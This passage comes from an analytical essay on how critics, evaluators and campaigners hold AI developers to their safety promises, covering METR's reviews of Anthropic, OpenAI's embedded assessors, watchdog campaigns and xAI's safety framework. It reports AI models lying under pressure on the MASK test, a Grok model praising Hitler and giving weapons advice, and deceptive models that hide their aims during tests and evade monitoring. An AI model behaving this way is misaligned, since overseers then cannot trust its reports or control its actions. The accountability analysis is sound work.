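Critics who hold developers to their promises can also fault companies that make none. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index ranks DeepSeek and Mistral far below Anthropic, even though they have fewer promises to retract. A developer therefore can't improve its grade by deleting its safety framework. But four of the nine companies in the Index still had no framework in June 2026, so a poor grade evidently isn't enough to make a company write one.

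Max Tegmark thinks the Index has more influence than that. He told Axios that the institute's survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that more than half the companies now took part, after showing little or no interest at first. This is only weak evidence that the Index changes conduct, because Tegmark runs the institute and answering a survey is a small concession.

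The Index also casts doubt on how much companies suffer for breaking promises. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment between the winter and summer editions. The institute's reviewers objected, as did newspapers and bloggers, but the company's overall score barely moved, perhaps because improvements elsewhere offset the loss. Punishing companies too lightly for dropping promises, or for making none, may be a greater danger than punishing too heavily those that make them.

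Critics can also respond by giving credit when a company keeps a promise that requires sacrifice. They rarely organise campaigns to praise anyone, but some praise as well as criticise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold stands that required considerable sacrifice and calls some of its other decisions deeply disappointing. The safeguards of May 2025 deserved such credit because Anthropic had promised them in advance and outsiders could later test them. But credit should depend on what a promise requires, or companies will receive it for promises they could not fail to keep.

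A company can also make its promises more binding by letting someone else decide. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve going ahead if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar risks. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. The extra approval makes the excuse harder to use, but the board could remove this requirement, since it can approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Governments can bind companies more firmly, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks by law. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, although some lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

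Critics can also hold developers with weaker safety practices to the promises they have made, as they did when they accused xAI of breaching a threshold it had set for itself. This approach works better on safety-branded developers mainly because they have promised more, and that advantage shrinks whenever one of them scales back its commitments.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic kept or added some promises with deadlines that outsiders can check. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, it said it would publish a risk report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and why it thought them acceptable. In certain cases it must also let outside experts read a nearly complete version of the report and comment on it publicly. It began inviting these reviews before the policy required them.

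METR reviewed the section on AI systems that automate AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, and published an updated review in May (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes anticipated in the updated review. A revision would be a modest result, but it would mean that an outside review could lead a developer to change a finished report.

METR's October review covered the section of the August report on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the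 company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review had considerable limits. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but none to its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but critics can't build a system of accountability that depends on a company choosing not to use its veto.

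Anthropic gave up the veto for the later work of the six METR staff it admitted in October. They work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, but it can't block their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic presented the arrangement as a way of keeping its September promise and mentioned the similar pledge in the White House accord it had signed. Criticism may have encouraged either promise, but the company didn't give it as a reason.

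In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside evaluators need to be able to publish disagreements like this one because the company set the threshold for itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report, so critics have to check which version of a promise applied to which model.

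The same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to describe what was missing where this wouldn't reveal the content, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

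Anthropic's explanation may be legitimate. People who fear a race should not want METR to publish methods that would speed up xAI or OpenAI. But a company can use the same rule to hide the evidence critics most want to judge it by, and outsiders can't tell when it does. The study still had some influence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the study had raised concern about recursive self-improvement and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation.

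In September, before the team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do the job at all, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it gave them. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some employees of AI companies, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. Gyges thinks rules for financial auditors would exclude many of those staff.

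The objection about authority is correct, for the reason Karpf gave about bank supervisors. The objection about independence is harder to settle. Close ties might make evaluators gentler or keep them from asking some questions. But in its autumn reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence and raised the possibility that Anthropic had crossed a threshold. A captured reviewer would probably have published less criticism.

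### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Altman promised employee-like access to OpenAI in September, after the news that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, gives each of its four assessors a different task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
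| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The work could still be valuable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company and can explain publicly what limited them. Transluce will see models' raw reasoning, many records from earlier training and testing, and at least one model that OpenAI has not released. It accepts no payment, and it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board even if OpenAI removes parts of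 the public version. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

But this was not what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and its first project lasts only six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might deter the employees with the most to say.

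Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up. But he argued that it fell short of Altman's pledge, and noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. A company that has made two promises can point only to the one it has kept, so critics need a record of the exact wording of both.

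OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

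## How campaigners have chosen their targets

Outside assessors can study a company only if it gives them access. Campaigners usually work without a company's cooperation, and they must choose a target before they know whether it will respond. Several have explained their choices publicly, so we can compare their reasons with what happened.

### The Midas Project and Cognition

The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, chose a company that lagged behind on safety for its first major campaign, launched in June 2024. The target was Cognition, a start-up less than a year old that investors had valued at $2 billion. Cognition made Devin, an AI agent that could browse the web, write code and run it. The Midas Project complained that Cognition had published no safety policy and had not answered its emails. It wanted the company to adopt a policy like those of leading developers, with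 tests for dangerous abilities.

Johnston had worked for The Humane League, an animal charity, and took his method from campaigns against eggs from caged hens. Most shoppers already disliked the cages but didn't think about them when they bought breakfast. Campaigners made the connection for them, one food company at a time, until nearly every large American food company had promised to switch. Johnston admitted that it was still unclear how many would keep the promise. He thought people similarly worried about AI in general, but that the worry had no effect on which AI products they used. In his view, a campaign against the least responsible companies could make that connection and push those companies to catch up with the rest of the industry.

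The plan relied on the more careful developers, because their safety frameworks were the standard that Cognition was supposed to meet. If those developers weaken their frameworks, campaigners have less to ask of a developer that lags behind.

One reader of the launch post thought Cognition was the wrong target. As far as the reader knew, Cognition adapted other companies' large general-purpose models instead of training its own. This probably took less than 1% of the computing power that had gone into making those models. The reader thought much of the danger from AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims would arise inside the big developers, when they used their own models for research. The reader also expected companies like Cognition to fade or be bought once the big developers made their own coding agents.

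Johnston mostly agreed that the big developers mattered more. But he wanted to win, and he thought larger companies probably took more effort to beat. Cognition made risky products, was far behind on safety and seemed "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". Animal campaigners had started with local restaurants that served foie gras and worked up to McDonald's. Johnston acknowledged that campaigners had less time to do this with AI.

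Another reader doubted that the method would work on a company that sells to businesses. Johnston replied that animal groups had done best with catering companies, which could lose a multimillion-dollar contract if a single hospital or university objected. He also cited a count of 586 animal welfare commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, some of which never sell to the public. The reader conceded the point. This evidence is encouraging for anyone who wants to press a developer like Anthropic, which depends on business customers. However, Johnston said that universities and hospitals care about hens partly because their students and clients do. A bank's customers are unlikely to know which coding agent the bank uses.

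Cognition published its first acceptable use policy on September 4, 2024, less than three months after the campaign began. The policy bars customers from using Cognition's products to write malicious code, run scams or break into other systems, and it allows the company to suspend those who do. It doesn't describe how Cognition tests its products for dangerous abilities, or what the company would do if it found any. The campaigners had asked Cognition to limit its own conduct, but it set limits for its customers instead. The response was therefore mostly symbolic, although the rules may help the company cut off someone who misuses Devin.

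Johnston counted the policy as a response to the campaign, but told donors on Manifund that he didn't think the campaign had been strong enough yet. The campaign may not have caused the policy, because a growing software company would probably have needed such rules anyway. The AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of AI agents, lists Cognition's safety policies as "Unknown" in its entry for the company's product, Devin.

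The difference between egg campaigns and AI campaigns may explain part of the failure. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient and can calculate the amount in advance. An AI developer that has to delay a product can't estimate the most it might lose. But Cognition could have published a testing policy without delaying anything, so the more likely explanation is that it had little to fear from a new group with one employee.

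Cognition has grown rather than faded. In 2026, its *More Devins in More Places* reported that revenue was running at $492 million a year and listed Goldman Sachs and the US Army as customers. The company also releases its own models. The critical reader therefore underestimated Cognition, but its growth is also a problem for Johnston's strategy, because campaigners who choose a company for its small size have to win before it grows.

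### Why the group turned to OpenAI

The Midas Project also did some work on OpenAI while Cognition was its main target, and in 2024 it helped lead a petition against OpenAI's drift from its original nonprofit mission. OpenAI later became the subject of the group's best-known work. In 2024 the group promised to expose the least responsible AI companies, but it now describes its job as monitoring the leading ones, and its website carries the slogan "Holding The Hyperscalers Accountable".

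Johnston had always meant to move on to bigger companies, but OpenAI also offered an unusual opportunity. It wanted to change its nonprofit structure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, were investigating the plan. Johnston set up a web page where people could write to them. He reasoned that the attorneys general have a duty to protect the public interest and rarely hear from ordinary people, since he had found almost no earlier letter campaigns addressed to them. He didn't expect them to block the change, but thought that close scrutiny might improve its terms. This time he was looking for a company that officials would soon make a decision about, rather than the one that behaved worst or gave way most easily.

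In June 2025 the group and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a long compilation of concerns about the company's governance, leadership and culture (Fortune, 2025). More than 10,000 people, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter with seven questions about the restructuring. OpenAI completed the restructuring later that year, so Johnston was right that officials wouldn't block it. It is much harder to say whether the letters improved the terms, because the attorneys general were already investigating and Elon Musk was fighting OpenAI in court.

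Cognition had ignored the group, but OpenAI served Johnston with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted all of the group's communications with journalists and others. Landymore reported in Futurism that, according to Johnston, it also wanted to know which former employees the group had spoken to and what they had discussed. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, which the nonprofits described as intimidation. OpenAI's Jason Kwon, defending a similar subpoena to the advocacy group Encode, said it was part of the company's lawsuit with Musk and was meant to reveal conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

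Whatever the motive, a group with a handful of staff faced the lawyers of one of the world's most valuable private companies. Employees considering talking to a watchdog also learned that OpenAI might later demand a record of the conversation. Research on other industries suggests that companies with plenty of cash are expensive to fight, and legal demands like these are one way they can add to the expense.

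By 2026 the group was also investigating the industry's political spending. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) credited the group's research with exposing questionable tactics by Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, and its affiliates.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter made the opposite choice from the one Johnston made in 2024. On September 1, 2025, the 45-year-old activist set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began a 30-day hunger strike, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. On the first day, he left a letter with the security guard asking Dario Amodei for a meeting. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations,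 and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

One commenter on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI, gave several reasons to protest at Anthropic rather than at the most reckless companies. The commenter admitted that those companies had seemed at first to be the natural targets.

One was that many of Anthropic's employees care about safety, so a starving man at the entrance would start arguments inside the company. The commenter believed that these employees and Amazon, a major investor, had been the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Reichstadter had a similar hope. He told a fellow striker the story of Abraham, who persuaded God to spare Sodom if it contained ten righteous people, and said he wanted to see whether Anthropic had ten people of integrity. Any arguments the strike started among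 the staff stayed inside the company. The July 2026 letter and the support for Jacob Coxon showed that the commenter was right about the employees, but they came almost a year after the strike, when AI had become much more capable, and nothing connects them to it.

The commenter also thought that Amodei would look inconsistent if he ignored the protest, because he had spoken so openly about the danger. Reichstadter used that openness, telling reporters that Anthropic's own chief executive acknowledged the technology put his life at risk. But two weeks into the strike, according to The San Francisco Standard, the company had not publicly responded. The commenter had thought a meeting with the leadership much more likely at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which may be true, but Reichstadter apparently didn't get one. Looking inconsistent would do Amodei little harm as long as few of Anthropic's customers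 or recruits were paying attention.

The commenter expected OpenAI to remove a protester sooner than Anthropic would, because members of StopAI, Reichstadter's group, had once chained themselves to OpenAI's premises. Anthropic did let Reichstadter stay. But the commenter had also suggested that employees would argue more if security guards dragged him away, so by letting the protest continue, Anthropic may have weakened it.

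The prediction that the strike would spread came closest to the truth. Within days, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi said he was there to support Reichstadter, who told Futurism that they had not coordinated the protests in advance. Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode, while Sheremet planned to continue. The fasts had spread to another leading developer, but not to xAI or Meta.

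Trazzi's demand was much easier to meet than Reichstadter's. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to stop too. This would have required almost nothing of the company unless its competitors joined in. A year later, both Hassabis and Amodei supported a coordinated slowdown, which is closer to Trazzi's request than to an immediate halt. Amodei said that new evidence about what AI could do had changed his mind, and didn't mention protesters. Reichstadter may have improved his chance of a hearing by choosing a company with sympathetic staff, but that couldn't make Anthropic willing to shut down its main business.

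### Elmore's case against sparing Anthropic

The LessWrong commenter favoured pressing Anthropic because somebody there might listen, but Holly Elmore of PauseAI US would press the company even if nobody did. When people asked why she attacked Anthropic when worse companies existed, she argued in *Anthropic delenda est* (2026) that it does the same harm as every other company trying to build superintelligence, as well as a harm unique to it. (The title adapts the Roman senator Cato's demand for the destruction of Carthage.)

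This extra harm comes from Anthropic's good reputation. By presenting itself as the company that can build superintelligence safely, Anthropic spreads the belief that somebody can, though Elmore says nobody knows whether that is true. People who think the industry contains one good company then hesitate to oppose the industry as a whole, which makes it harder to regulate. Elmore adds that Anthropic has given its competitors an excuse, because they too can say that they build AI to keep worse people from leading. That justification leaves out what Anthropic might do to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

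Elmore calls this safetywashing, which means using talk of safety to gain approval that a company's conduct doesn't earn. Anthropic has earned some approval for its protection against misuse, since Claude's safeguards held when FAR.AI attacked them. The charge is stronger on the risk of losing control of AI, since the company's head of alignment science says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Elmore also alleges that Anthropic's lobbyists have privately opposed rules the company seemed to support. That allegation rests largely on private dealings that outsiders can't check, and Amodei has since publicly proposed binding rules.

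Elmore doesn't need to prove that Anthropic is hypocritical, because even a fully deserved good reputation could protect the industry from regulation. She would need to show that Anthropic's existence weakens public demand for regulation, which nobody has measured. Some evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic's staff have given critics some of their best testimony, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development after Coxon resigned from the company. A developer that repeatedly warns that its product could kill everyone may reassure some people and alarm others.

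Many people advise Elmore to press only xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Her other argument is that if critics did this and brought all three down, they would have won the race for Anthropic, which "would be the last one standing".

But this outcome is bad only compared with a world where nobody builds superintelligence. In the illustrative two-company model used earlier, removing the careless rival would cut the total risk from 14% to 10%, because the careful developer would be certain to lead. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it is clearly ahead would also apply. A critic who thinks Anthropic is safer than its competitors should therefore prefer this outcome to the present race.

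Elmore would reply that such promises are worth little, since by her count Anthropic has already dropped its safety commitments twice. She also fears that the winner of the race would dominate the world and violate everyone else's rights, which could happen even if its AI worked exactly as intended. The model leaves out that danger. But critics are far from bringing down OpenAI or Google, and The Midas Project couldn't get a testing policy even from a start-up. Elmore's argument is a good reason not to promise Anthropic permanent immunity, but it is little help in deciding where a small group should spend the next few months.

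### Whether equal blame removes the reward for improving

Critics who blame every developer equally may leave none of them with a reason to improve. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, a forum post that appears to be Johnston's and predates his campaign against Cognition, raises this concern about another group's advertisements. The advertisements criticized safety frameworks and quoted AI leaders' own admissions that things could go catastrophically wrong. The post warns that leaders might stop making such admissions if critics used their words against them, and that companies might stop publishing imperfect frameworks if publishing them brought more trouble than publishing nothing. Public attention would also shift away from developers who never mentioned the danger.

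Suppose a company would lose 3 units by taking a precaution and currently loses 8 units from blame. If critics would respond to the precaution by cutting the blame to 4, the company gains 1 unit overall by taking it, but if they would keep the blame at 8, the company loses 3.

Animal campaigners try to avoid this mistake. When the fried-chicken chain Popeyes promised better conditions for its chickens, the charity Mercy for Animals publicly praised it, although the post's author thought there was probably still abuse in its supply chain. The praise showed other chains that they could benefit from making the same promise.

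Readers raised good objections. One argued that if company leaders believe AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the public ought to know, and would be right to ask why they are building it. Another believed that leaders would never go quiet, because they would then lose their influence over the debate. This reader also argued that a movement does best when some groups attack companies and others praise them.

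The author agreed that extreme groups can make moderate demands look more reasonable, which researchers call the radical flank effect. But he thought it mattered what they attacked. In his experience, calling cage-free eggs a scam had not helped anyone win that reform. It had strengthened the belief that the reform was meaningless, although evidence showed that it nearly halved the time hens spent suffering. The reader then withdrew the objection.

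The fear that leaders would go quiet has not come true at Anthropic, which warned of existential risk in its share prospectus. It is harder to tell whether developers have weakened their frameworks to give critics less to attack. Several have weakened their pause commitments, but they blamed competition, and a company that did it to avoid criticism would be unlikely to admit it.

None of this is likely to persuade Elmore. She wants every company to stop, not to adopt better frameworks, so she has no reason to reward one for anything less. The disagreement is partly about what to demand. A critic who would welcome partial improvements needs to treat companies differently when they behave differently, and can do so while asking all of them to stop. For example, a critic can say that Claude's safeguards are harder to break than Grok's and still oppose Anthropic building superintelligence.

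### One standard for every company

A scorecard lets campaigners criticise every developer without blaming them all equally. Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe, ran one called AI Lab Watch. He listed actions that companies could take to make AI safer, collected public information on what each was doing, and scored seven companies against the same list. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) announced a version that he had rewritten from scratch that May.

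The standard was severe. According to Stein-Perlman, no company scored above 5% for protecting its models and code against theft by the world's most capable hackers. The ranking also changed from category to category. In a copy of the scorecard from July 2025, Stein-Perlman gave Anthropic 35% for sharing information about risks, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 13%. For planning how to handle dangerous AI, Google DeepMind came first with 26%, followed by Anthropic with 14% and OpenAI with 0%. A campaigner could use such a breakdown to ask each company to improve in its weakest area.

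However, campaigners who apply a common standard still make choices when they design it. Stein-Perlman had to decide which actions to list, how much each was worth and which companies to include. He included Microsoft but not Alibaba, Mistral or Z.ai. He admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and than any existing substitute. Another reader called the percentages guesswork and asked what a score of 37% meant. The numbers help readers find large differences quickly, but a gap of a few points between two companies means very little.

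The company employee who questioned the scores came, tellingly, from Anthropic, which was near the top. A low score gives a company a reason to improve only if somebody there, or a customer, recruit or official, sees it and minds. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek all scored 0% for sharing information about risks. A company at zero can't score any lower on that measure, and if it has never claimed to be careful, the score doesn't contradict anything it has said.

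The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has run longer and attracted more press, so it is a better test of whether scores influence the lowest-rated companies. Announcing the winter edition, Cumming (2025) welcomed the fact that five companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. In the summer of 2026 the number was still five, and none of the three companies with failing grades had replied.

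Z.ai did reply, but its case shows that a reply may mean little. In the winter edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reported that the company had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk, and counted this as a meaningful step. Z.ai still had an F for existential safety in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), though it may yet produce the plan. Meta's grade did improve, but one company's small rise is weak evidence that the Index caused it.

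Johnston judged companies by a standard they would find harder to dismiss, because they had agreed to it themselves. In February 2025, when the commitments made in Seoul fell due, he published the Seoul Tracker, a report card on whether each of the sixteen original signatories had kept its promise. He found that compliance and the quality of the policies were both much worse than he had hoped. He saw little urgency among the companies, though many people had expected them to compete on safety to win talent and trust, and he thought their policies differed mostly in how vague they were. He hoped the report card would at least help outsiders see that some policies deserved more trust than others. That aim is more realistic than shaming the worst companies directly, since a government or a large customer can act on a poor grade even if the company ignores it.

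Scorecards also have to be kept up to date to stay useful, whereas a campaign can end when the company gives in. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, and after that companies could no longer raise their scores there by improving.

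## The 2025 criticism of xAI and what followed

xAI offers the nearest thing to a test of whether a weaker-practice developer responds to critics. Between February 2025 and December 2026 it faced complaints from watchdogs and rivals, a scandal that ordinary people could see for themselves, and its first binding safety rules. These mostly came months apart, so the dates and the company's own explanations give some idea of what each achieved.

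### A draft and a missed deadline

On February 10, 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft of its safety framework that left many of the limits blank. For example, a model would have to score below "X%" on a test of lying, and xAI suggested 50%. xAI admitted that it had not fully developed its plans for preventing loss of control, and promised an updated framework within three months.

The draft covered less than it seemed to, because xAI expected to apply it only to models "not currently in development". That December, xAI (2025) disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast in about September 2024. The draft therefore exempted all three, which became xAI's main releases from July to September 2025.

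xAI's three-month deadline for publishing the framework passed on May 10. The Midas Project pointed this out, and Wiggers (2025) reported it on TechCrunch three days later in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. xAI published the framework more than three months after the deadline. The missed date was an easy news story, but xAI had never marketed itself as cautious and seems to have lost little by ignoring the deadline.

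### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI launched Grok 4 in July. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), it claimed the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very advanced problems. It published no system card. Around the same time, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* that employees of the two rival companies had publicly objected to xAI's conduct. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but he called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He complained that xAI had released no results from tests of dangerous abilities and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons,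 drugs and suicide methods. He said he could not tell whether xAI had done any safety training. He added that even DeepSeek's R1 model sometimes had to be jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safeguards) before it would help with such things.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI, Barak's employer, had problems of their own. Fortune (2025) had reported in April that OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late. But Marks argued that these companies at least did some safety assessment before a release and documented their findings, and that xAI did not.

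Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, replied that the company had run some tests for dangerous capabilities. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) noted that he gave no results. His reply exposed a weakness in Marks's claim, because a company that publishes nothing may still have run tests. But outsiders still couldn't answer Marks's questions about which tests xAI ran, whether it ran them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

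xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about a system card. It was much quicker to deal with behaviour that its users could see. It apologised for the Hitler posts. Soon after launching Grok 4 it also said it had found two related faults. When users asked the new model for its surname, it searched the web and came back with the "MechaHitler" joke, and when they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Elon Musk thought. xAI changed Grok's instructions and published the changes. These repairs were cheap, and the embarrassment was on X, the social network that Musk owns.

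### Whether to believe a competitor

Barak and Marks both worked for companies that stood to gain if customers distrusted Grok. That is a good reason to be skeptical of anything they said that nobody else could check, including Marks's statement that xAI did nothing to assess safety. Marks had no way of knowing this, and Hendrycks, who had inside knowledge as an adviser to xAI, denied it. Hendrycks's denial warrants similar skepticism because of his role and because he offered no evidence.

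Nobody had to trust them on their central complaint, because anyone could check that xAI had published no system card. Simon Willison (2025), an independent software developer, also pointed this out and told xAI it would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok. Unlike Willison, rivals knew from their own work what an AI developer can test before a release and how much effort it takes to write up the results, so xAI could hardly tell them that the demand was impractical.

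The content of the criticism also counts in its favour. A competitor looking for an advantage would probably not compare xAI unfavourably with DeepSeek or mention the failings of other American developers. The standard was awkward for OpenAI too, since it had refused to publish a card for GPT-4.1 three months earlier. In 2026 Marks publicly supported Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the company, so Marks is evidently willing to embarrass his own employer.

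Commercial ties can also keep rivals quiet. According to Willison, Anthropic has since made a deal with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to use all the capacity of the Colossus data centre. The deal gives Anthropic's managers a reason to avoid a quarrel with xAI's owner, and outsiders would not notice if Anthropic's staff chose to keep criticism to themselves.

### What xAI published in August

On August 20, 2025, about five weeks after its rivals complained, xAI (2025) published its finished framework. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI's first model card, has the same date.

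Critics can claim little credit for the framework, because xAI had promised it in February and delivered it late. They can claim more for the model card, because xAI had released earlier models without one and its rivals had just asked for one. The card came out about six weeks after the model, a delay not much worse than Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring.

European rules had also begun to apply in August, and xAI gave no reason for its timing, so the critics may not deserve all the credit. But xAI kept publishing model cards, for Grok Code Fast 1 in August, Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, all before California could require them.

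The model itself also changed. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch reported in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that Grok 4 had come out in July with no meaningful safeguards. About a week after xAI announced that it had added some, the model still answered a direct request for instructions for making a nerve agent. By the following week it refused. This change addressed one of Barak's complaints, so it is the best candidate for a substantive improvement won by critics, though Stein-Perlman doubted that the new safeguards would stop a persistent attacker.

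He also found that xAI had edited the card without saying so. The first version cited testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to support its claim that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional. A day or two later, xAI removed the institute's name but kept the claim and the card's original date.

### A limit on lying

The framework set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions, and it had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI had dropped the other limits it floated in February, including ceilings on six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills and several measures of whether a model values power.

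MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) first puts a model in a situation where it has a reason to lie. For example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask the same thing in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. They count a lie if the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies.

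A model can stay under the limit without often being honest, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on 14%. On the remaining 23%, it evaded the question or had no settled belief.

xAI used this test as its main safeguard against loss of control, reasoning that a deceptive model is harder to control. Stein-Perlman thought it had almost nothing to do with the danger. People who fear losing control of AI mainly fear a model that pursues aims of its own and hides them. Such a model would have every reason to behave well during a test, so a good score can't distinguish it from a safe one. MASK mostly catches the reverse problem, a model so obedient that it will say something false because its instructions call for it. Stein-Perlman added that a limit of one lie in two would be far too lenient even if the test were relevant, and that a score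 loses its meaning once a company trains its models to improve it.

He preferred methods that start by assuming a model might be untrustworthy. A developer can restrict what the model can do and watch it for sabotage, or have researchers audit it for hidden aims. These methods take more work than running a benchmark, and he thought xAI had only a few safety staff. His argument goes a little too far in one respect. Developers increasingly rely on models to report their own actions, so it matters for control whether a model will say false things under pressure. That is a reason to measure honesty, but it doesn't make a 50% limit useful.

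### The limit fails within a week

xAI's next model broke the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated August 26, gives the model a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI announced the model that week and mentioned that it had "quietly released" it a week earlier under the codename "sonic", which xAI then kept updating in response to users' comments. People were therefore already using a version of the model in about the same week that xAI published the limit.

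xAI didn't mention the limit in the card. It wrote that the score raised no serious concerns because the model was for programming, and few people would use it as a general assistant. It also considered the overall risk low because the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4. The high score, it suggested, might come from safety training that taught the model to answer every question without a clearly harmful purpose.

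The second reason has some merit, since a less capable model can do less damage, but the limit had no exemption for weaker models or for programming. In both its February draft and its December framework, xAI allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh a bad result on one benchmark, but it didn't invoke any such exception for this model. The first reason is worse, because a coding agent runs commands on people's computers. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, Gallagher says loss of control is arguably a greater risk there than in conversation.

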